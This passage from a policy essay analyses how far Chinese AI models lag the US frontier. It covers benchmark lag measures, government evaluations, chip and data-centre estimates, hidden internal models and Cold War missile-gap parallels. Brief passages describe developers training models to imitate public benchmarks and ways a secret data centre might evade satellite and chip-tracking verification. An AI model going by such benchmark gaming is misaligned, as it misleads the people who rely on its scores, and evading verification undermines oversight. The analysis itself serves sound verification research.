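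This is a useful measure of how fast methods spread. It is less useful for measuring the distance to the current leader, because the closed laboratories release several better models while the followers are catching up with the first one. Three eras are also very few points to infer a trend from. SemiAnalysis also cautions that its staff still prefer to work with Claude Fable 5, even though Kimi K3 may beat that model on the firm's chosen tests.

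### Public and held-out tasks

Both of CAISI's held-out tests showed large gaps, which fits a wider pattern of open models lagging further behind on private benchmarks. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, published online in 2026, measured how long open models took to reach each score threshold after a closed model first reached it, with thresholds usually set at every 5 percent. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro's lag is likewise larger than DeepSeek's.

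The likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that a company can build practice tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark and train its model on those, which doesn't require having seen the answers. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, and warns that its own estimate of the gap may be too small as a result.

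CAISI's two software tests are fairly directly comparable because they cover the same domain. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the held-out PortBench. The gap is also larger on PortBench when measured in odds. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-Bench Verified and 4.5 times DeepSeek's on PortBench.

But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The three tests with large gaps also differ from the rest in the kind of task they set. Two require a model to work through a long task using software tools, and the third uses unfamiliar puzzles, so DeepSeek might have done badly on similar public tests too. The 17-benchmark analysis has the same problem. All of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so nobody can separate the effect of privacy from the effect of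 the subject.

Private testing can also understate what open models can do. A tester who wants to keep tasks secret may run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can lower the score without the tester noticing. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's weights on servers it controlled. Closed laboratories have also had some access to supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have made the American lead on that test look longer than it was.

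So the public benchmarks probably understate the lag, but nobody should read the difference between five months and nine as a measurement of cheating.

### Which abilities count

CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test. If CAISI had weighted all nine tests equally, mathematics, DeepSeek's best domain, would have counted three times as much as ARC-AGI-2. Neither choice is wrong, but they would produce different estimates of the lag.

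A single score can hide how models differ from one subject to another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above DeepSeek, which implies about three times DeepSeek's odds on every task under the formula, yet DeepSeek did better in mathematics and, narrowly, on FrontierScience. A university mathematics department and a software company could therefore each be right to rank a different model first for their own purposes.

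In July CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Zhipu had claimed that the model was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8, but both scored 91 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

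The tests may partly explain why CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months to six between two reports less than two months apart. The July report omits abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had been 33 points behind, leaving only four domains. On the eight tests that both reports cover, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. It led by 7 points on hacking challenges and by about 2 or less on five others, and it was slightly worse on PortBench and PUMaC. CAISI nevertheless matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it had matched to DeepSeek.

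Cloutier and colleagues also found that GLM-5.2 had reached the level of GPT-5.2, using a different set of benchmarks that did not include PortBench. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber ability, and the gap it found depended on the type of task. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, as it had in CAISI's cyber tests. But on a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

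The lag within a single domain was therefore four or seven months, depending on the length of the tasks. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

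Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a small selection of cyber tests and found Kimi K3 well below the best American models but above GLM-5.2. On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated network attack, while the best American models nearly finished it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

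The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind in hacking, but the institutes did not test mathematics, science or general programming, so Moonshot may have nearly caught up in those areas. A model's score on the same benchmark can also vary a little between tests. GLM-5.2 got 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

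### How testers count the months

Two testers can also agree on every score and still report different lags, because they may differ on when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI publishes one of the most widely used measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the index places around 40 benchmarks on a single scale using a method similar in spirit to item response theory. GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 about 158 and Kimi K2.6 about 152.

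Epoch found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To test this, Epoch redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the redraws.

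That rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. When Epoch used the same models, tests and scores but required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Four months is the better estimate of how long it takes before an open model might be as good as the closed one, and six months is the better estimate of how long it takes before it probably is.

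The choice of starting date also affects the gap, though less. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public, which put Kimi K3 95 days behind. In July scaling01 had counted from the day Moonshot launched the model and put it only 37 to 49 days behind. The weights were due up to eleven days after the launch, so the starting date explains only a small part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the tests, because the two calculations used different indexes from the same firm, Artificial Analysis.

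| Model | Basis of the comparison | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu's claim about coding | up to 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber; AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
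| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four domains; Cloutier and colleagues | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |

*Lags behind the American frontier for three Chinese models released between April and July 2026.*

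The longest estimated lag for each model is at least three times the shortest. The shortest figures for DeepSeek and Zhipu come from the developers' own claims, but Kimi K3's comes from an independent index, so excluding the companies' claims would not remove the disagreement.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for China

Epoch, Raschka, and Cloutier and colleagues all compare open models with closed ones. Their results apply to the US–China gap only while the best open model is Chinese and no Chinese company has a better closed one.

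Raschka put Amazon's Ergo about six months behind. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag in December 2026 could have risen from three months to about six, even with no change in China's AI capabilities.

The substitution works reasonably well for the models of 2025 and 2026. From July 2024 onward, the 17-benchmark analysis found almost the same results when it counted only Chinese open models as when it counted all open models. Before then, the Chinese lag was noticeably longer because the best open models came from elsewhere, notably Meta.

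In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag since January 2023 at three months, with a difference of 7 points on its index. The 2026 averages were four months and 8 points. Despite this increase, the Chinese lag could have shrunk over the same period, because the earlier average includes more than a year in which American open models made the open-weight lag shorter.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing difference

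CAISI observed that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. If American progress is speeding up, the difference in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays constant.

Suppose the leader gains 40 points a month on CAISI's scale and the follower repeats its path exactly eight months later. The follower is 320 points behind, and the leader's odds of solving any task are about six times higher. Then the leader speeds up to 60 points a month. The follower keeps gaining 40 points a month for the next eight months, because it is still repeating the leader's earlier progress. The lag stays at exactly eight months, but the difference in points grows by 20 each month until it reaches 480, when the leader's odds are 14 times higher. On a task that the leader solves 90 percent of the time, the follower's chance falls from 61 percent to 39 percent.

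Something similar may have happened to Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Before its release, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). On 23 October the new model cut the gap to 3 points, scoring 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

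Over those six weeks the gap in points almost quadrupled, while the lag on Raschka's measure less than doubled, from 52 days at launch to 93. The two measures use different indexes, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from one version to the next, so some of the movement may not reflect a real change in the gap. Raschka used the firm's Progress Index instead because it keeps models from different years on a common scale.

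The better measure depends on the decision. AISI reports the gap in months because defenders need to know how long they have before an openly available model can do what today's closed ones can. A company choosing between two models this week should instead look at the difference in their scores on work like its own.

### A government testing its rival

CAISI's eight-month figure is the longest in the table, and CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip export controls. Its September 2025 announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation described the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The later eight-month estimate relies partly on PortBench, which outsiders cannot run.

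CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on the results. If so, it could not have run 20 tests and kept the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. But the initial choice of tests can also favour one side, for example by including subjects where American models are already known to be strong, and fixing the list in advance does not prevent this. It also does not stop CAISI from changing the list between reports, as the missing abstract reasoning results in July show.

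CAISI's technical choices are also debatable. It limited how many tokens a model could use on the long software and hacking tasks to make the comparison fair on effort, but this could hurt a model that reasons at great length. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens on the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which makes sense for measuring ability but overstates what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

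Still, much of what CAISI published counts against the suspicion that it is engaged in advocacy. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 at mathematics and was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Zhipu recommended, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Two of the nine tests for DeepSeek, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, came from OpenAI, and they were among the tests on which DeepSeek came closest to OpenAI's model.

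The conclusion also doesn't depend on PortBench alone. DeepSeek was also 33 points behind on puzzles that an outside foundation controls and 39 points behind on hacking challenges that anyone can try. CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its scoring method. Until then, outsiders can't check the PortBench scores, but they can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run the seven public tests themselves.

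## What can be seen of a rival's AI and what cannot

CORONA's photographs showed roughly how many missile sites the Soviet Union had, but little about the missiles themselves. AI analysts are in nearly the opposite position. They can study a Chinese model in detail once its developer publishes the weights, but they cannot survey all the models that Chinese developers have built. In September 1961 the American agencies knew that they had good coverage of more than half of the likely missile areas, whereas nobody outside China knows what share of the country's best models is public.

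### What there is to count

In an essay for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis considers the Cold War a poor guide because countries don't stockpile AI. In earlier arms races, he writes, people could tell who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. There are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a writer can choose a set to support any story. Lewis prefers revenue and market share as measures of a company's success.

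He makes the old counts sound easier than they were, given the confusion in 1960 between missiles in inventory and missiles on launchers. But launchers were at least what Americans feared, and AI has no comparable unit to count. A developer can run copies of one model on thousands of machines, so the number of models a country has means little. The number of chips limits how many copies it can run, but the same chips can do more with a better model.

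Lewis's own measure has problems too. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. The American lead looks enormous by that measure, but the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in Raschka's comparison. Moonshot publishes its weights, so its revenue is a poor guide to the quality of its models.

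*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object to such comparisons because AI is digital and hard to detect, but Hatz replies that learning where a nuclear method fails is useful. Satellite photography partly works for AI because data centres are large and fixed, as missile launchers were.

### Released models and published papers

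A test of a released model establishes a minimum for what a country's AI can do. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can solve a problem, China has a model that can solve it. If Kimi fails, China may still have a model that can, because the tester may have used Kimi badly or another Chinese laboratory may have a better model that it has not released.

The software around a model also affects the result. Programmers build tools that let a model run code, keep notes and check its own work, and they keep improving these tools after the model's release, so the same weights may be able to do more in December than in July. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that company staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. An outsider who tests the public version of a closed model could therefore miss abilities that are available to staff.

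Companies' papers and announcements explain how they built a model, but they can leave out the details that matter most to a rival. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, needs far more computing than the later stages. Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. If DeepSeek did the pre-training on Ascend chips, China depends much less on Nvidia than if it used them only for the later stages.

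### Data centres seen from orbit

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of what satellites can show. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the June 2025 date on traces of motion in the cooling-tower fans. Cars parked outside another building were one sign that it had opened. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing.

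Epoch estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts add up the power of different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's top speed by an H100's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

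The photographs show the cooling equipment, from which Epoch can estimate the power supply. To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch also has to know which chips are inside and how full the racks are. It assumes the chips are Huawei's, based partly on company disclosures, and uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent. Full racks would raise the estimate to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

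The type of chip can matter even more. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 170 MW would run about 130,000 of them. A building full of Nvidia chips could do 60 percent more computing than one full of Huawei chips and look the same from orbit. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing.

Estimates for the whole country are less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published figures for China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They counted over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 gigawatts for the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026), in a note on similar data, treat the Chinese figures as minimums because the data cover only verified systems.

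### Following the chips

Another approach is to add up chip sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally abroad, 452,000 that smugglers brought in, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

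Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started instead from the computing that China's AI industry would need and reached almost the same number. The two analysts did not compare results until both had finished. Corvino warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Their agreement makes a very large error less likely but does little to narrow the range.

Chinese secrecy explains only part of the spread, because American companies' computing is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI puts the computing available to Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI is easier to judge because it disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

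Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing also depend on what analysts include. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Its later study of customs and production records gives about 10 percent since 2022. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14 percent.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out an official Chinese figure. In a government speech, an official put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about half as fast. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million.

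### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His statement is good evidence that smuggling happens, but he did not say how much. Colonel Penkovsky's description of the Soviet missile force in 1961 also gave no quantity.

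Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the missing 50,000 among the chips that may have gone to China.

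Epoch added up cases like this from indictments and news investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then guessed that between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling comes to light, with 25 percent as its central guess, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. That range would put the total anywhere from 375,000, if 80 percent comes to light, to 3 million, if only 10 percent does. After discounting doubtful allegations and adding evidence from Chinese resellers, Epoch estimated 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

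The method resembles the Air Force's 1955 bomber calculation, in which analysts combined a reasonable count with a guess about what they had not seen. Epoch publishes its guess and the resulting range, so readers can substitute their own guess. A single new case can change such estimates substantially. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

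Trade records provide a partial check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing the records would not reveal chips missing from both.

Rented chips are harder to count. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates Chinese companies' use of cloud computing at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's range is 600,000 to 1.8 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule on overseas data centres, so it may be too high.

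| Quantity, in H100-equivalents | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's computing | 1 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 |
| All computing available to China | 1.8 million | 4.8 million | 2.7 |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 | 1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Cloud computing rented by Chinese companies | 670,000 | 9 million | 13 |

*Ranges from four outside estimates. The last row gives rough lower and upper bounds.*

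American companies hold much of the missing information about rented chips in their customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves firms based in China, and none would say. Congress or the Commerce Department could require them to report it, whereas American officials could not require the Soviet Union to report its launch sites.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

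OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think such delays have since become shorter. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The delay for Mythos Preview was at least six weeks, and even then only selected partners could use it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that companies may never release some of the models they use internally.

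These delays affect the published lags, which compare release dates. If both companies wait equally long before releasing a model, the delays cancel out. Otherwise, the true lag is the published lag plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after the Anthropic model it matched. If Anthropic had held its model for six weeks and Moonshot had released Kimi immediately, the true lag would be 94 days. If Moonshot had waited six weeks and Anthropic had not waited, it would be 10 days. If Moonshot had instead waited as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and Anthropic had not waited, China would be about four months ahead.

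The last case is unlikely, but tests of released models cannot rule it out. The known delays are all American, which suggests that the published lags are more often too short than too long. Chinese companies also have good reason to release a strong model quickly, because they compete hard for customers at home. But nobody has measured the Chinese delays, and similar arguments about motives misled American analysts about the Soviet Union.

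The hidden part of the gap may grow. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would help competitors. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models expected them to be kept internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee thought that companies would keep their best model and sell smaller ones distilled from it, partly to prevent rivals from distilling the original.

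Projections would lose the most accuracy if that happened. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies use their strongest internal models to build the next ones. An analyst could measure today's public lag correctly and still misjudge next year's, because the models driving the change are not public.

### Military and intelligence uses

Military use is hard to see even when the model is public. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese armed forces have used DeepSeek in modernising their health system. Anyone can test DeepSeek's weights, but outsiders cannot see what private data an army has trained them on or which military systems it has connected them to. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever puts them to use faster.

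The same article estimates that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. If so, a three-month lag between models is weak evidence of the military balance. To estimate that balance, an analyst would need to know about military training, equipment and command systems, which armies keep secret whether or not they involve AI.

### Whether a large secret programme would leave traces

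An argument like Roland Inlow's about missing construction workers applies to AI, because a large secret programme would need chips, electricity and people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who would know about a data centre and might reveal it.

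In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be to escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually needs a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside such a small building. In one study, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

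Those limits apply when nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an underwater data centre would be hard to find by satellite, and a developer could spread training over many small sites. The power supply need not be visible either, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s.

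Chip records set a rough upper limit on the number of chips a hidden Chinese programme could have. Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is worldwide, so a hidden Chinese programme would probably have far fewer.

The argument from inputs works well against a very large secret programme. A programme inside China that matched OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need almost all of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country. That would leave Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba with almost no domestic chips for their publicly available models, which would make the programme very hard to hide.

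A small secret programme is harder to rule out than a large one. OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers, which a secret programme would not need to do. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents might be enough to train a strong model, although Chinese developers would still have fewer chips for experiments than their American competitors.

A company can also train a secret model in a known data centre. A missile launcher has one purpose, but a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train an unreleased model the next. Even a complete map of China's data centres would show only how much computing power China could put into such a model.

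### Bluffing and hiding strength

Missy Cummings, a researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says a country could easily fake AI progress. She worries that other countries might then spend a great deal trying to copy an ability that nobody has. She also thinks a reputation for strong AI could matter as much as having it.

Khrushchev's claim to be mass-producing missiles lasted because Americans could not inspect his factories. A similar bluff about AI would have to be about a model or weapon that outsiders cannot test, since testers would probably expose a weak open-weight model within days. A company can also make a real model look better than it is by training it for public tests, but that model still has at least some of the claimed ability.

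Chinese companies and the Chinese government may also hide strength for reasons other than keeping a good model from competitors. A company that trained a model on smuggled chips would have reason to say as little as possible about its hardware. Beijing might want to hide a strong military model, or to exaggerate a model's strength to deter the United States. Since both motives are plausible, a company's silence is weak evidence of either strength or weakness.

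Companies cannot easily hide a breakthrough, though. In the interviews about automated research, some researchers cited leaks by insiders, commercial pressure and the industry's habit of boasting. Soviet missile crews worked under much stricter secrecy and did not need to attract investors.

### The view from China

Chinese analysts can send questions to some of the leading American models but cannot download the weights, so they cannot test these models as freely as Americans can test Kimi. For Mythos Preview, they have to rely mostly on what Anthropic and the people it gave access to choose to publish. They can learn more about American hardware, because several of the largest companies report to shareholders and OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity.

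Chinese experts' public estimates are similar to American ones. Zhang Yaqin estimates a gap of two or three months, close to the one Raschka measured. But Zhang, too, can compare only released models. If Chinese officials believe that American laboratories are holding back much stronger models, tests of Claude or GPT will not prove them wrong.

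## Whether estimates of the rival drive the reaction

If Chinese officials believe that American laboratories are hiding much stronger models, they may spend more on AI to catch up. American officials would notice the spending and might take it as proof that China is racing. In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, wrote equations to describe this kind of spiral.

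### An arms race with one mistaken side

Let x be the first country's arms and y the second's. With an added factor m for misperception, Richardson's equations are

dx/dt = k·m·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. For the first country, k is how strongly it reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its existing arms holds it back, and g is the rate at which it would build arms even without a rival, because of old grievances, ambition or pressure at home. The letters l, b and h mean the same for the second country. The first country estimates its rival's arms at m times their true number, while the second country's estimate is accurate.

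Suppose that k and l are 0.5, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10.

| m | First country's arms | Second country's arms | What the first believes the second has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | no resting level | no resting level | – |

*Levels at which both countries stop building.*

In a hypothetical arms race, two countries start with 20 weapons each, and the first begins to estimate its rival's arsenal at twice its true size. It thinks the rival has 40, so it builds up to 30. The rival correctly sees 30 and builds up to 25. The first country takes that for 50 and builds up to 35, and so on until they settle at 40 and 30. The first country then believes its rival has 60, so it thinks it is 20 behind when it is 10 ahead. The second country's estimates were correct throughout, but it ends up with 50% more weapons than it started with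 because it is responding to a real build-up.

The buildup stops only if k·m·l is smaller than a·b, which here means m must be below 4. If m is 4 or more, each round of increases is at least as large as the last.

The model also predicts that, with the countries at 40 and 30, the first would want only 25 once it learned the truth, and both would then drift back to 20. The record of 1961 contradicts this prediction.

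The size of the American error is hard to reconcile with the model. The agencies' projection of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. With m at 40, the two countries would reach equilibrium only if k times l were below 0.025, a tenth of the value assumed above. Either American planners reacted far less than proportionally to the projection, or something outside the model, such as a budget, stopped the buildup.

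### What the United States built

The bomber gap fits the model fairly well at first. In 1956 Congress voted about $900 million more for the Air Force than Eisenhower had requested, and the Pentagon raised its B-52 production goal, then cut it the next year when the estimates of Soviet bombers began to fall. But the American bomber force did not shrink to match the corrected figures. In October 1961 the United States had 600 heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union had roughly 200 at most.

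After the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik in 1957, the United States started or increased funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes, by Bird and Bird's count. It also began new aid for science students. The Navy brought forward its first missile submarines, armed with Polaris missiles, from 1963 to 1960. In February 1958, the Air Force got approval to develop Minuteman. The Pentagon ordered production of two shorter-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, and later stationed them in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

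Most of these missiles were already in development before Sputnik, and the Soviet rocket was real, so an accurate projection would not have prevented all of this, but it might well have reduced the hurry. Thor and Jupiter were stopgaps, and planners would have needed them less if they had known that the Soviet Union would have only four launchers in 1961.

In March 1961 Kennedy added to the build-up by asking for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production. By then McNamara and his deputy had privately decided that any missile gap favoured the United States, although the official estimate had not yet fallen.

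In September the official estimate fell too. Under the model, American arms should then have declined. Within days, McNamara sent Kennedy a draft plan for nuclear forces up to 1967 that gave the Air Force hundreds of Minutemen, though far fewer than it wanted. The planned number of Minutemen fluctuated for three years before settling at 1,000 at the end of 1964. The United States also deployed 54 Titan II missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The 1,000 Minutemen alone were eight times the highest number of Soviet launchers that the September estimate projected for mid-1963.

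### Fear or politics

McNamara later gave an explanation based on fear. In a San Francisco speech in September 1967, he said that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States had to insure itself against that. He said it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He called the general pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon". On this account, the factor m persisted after the September estimate because photographs had corrected the count of existing launchers but could not show how many the Soviet Union would build by 1967.

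In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian scholar Desmond Ball made the fullest case that the size of the US missile force came from bargaining among McNamara, the Air Force, the White House and Congress, rather than from estimates of Soviet forces. Kennedy had promised a stronger defence in his campaign, and McNamara, who was cancelling other Air Force projects, needed to give the service something in return. In David Halberstam's account of the Kennedy administration, White House staff thought 450 Minuteman missiles would be enough. McNamara agreed but proposed 950 because he believed Congress would not accept fewer.

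James Dick asked in the title of a 1972 article who had opened a missile gap. The United States had, if the gap is measured in deployed missiles.

Ball's reading explains the final number better. A planner insuring against Soviet production would have had some reason to revise the total as evidence came in, and a round 1,000 looks more like a settlement than a calculation. McNamara also had a reason to describe a political deal as prudence. But an estimate can keep affecting a budget after the agencies have withdrawn it, and the politics here depended partly on the old estimates. Senators had spent three years hearing that the Soviet Union was far ahead, which made them more likely to punish McNamara for a small force, and Kennedy made his promises while that belief was common.

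The corrected estimate made some difference. Bird and Bird say it gave the government its first basis in over seven years for putting its weapons purchases in rational order, which the government did in 1962 and 1963. McNamara would have found it much harder to refuse the Air Force several thousand Minutemen if the agreed estimate had still shown hundreds of Soviet launchers.

### The Soviet reply and Cuba

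Richardson's second equation predicts that the Soviet Union would arm in reply, but at first it did nearly the opposite. In January 1960, with the American build-up well under way, Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the Soviet armed forces, relying instead on missiles that he mostly did not have.

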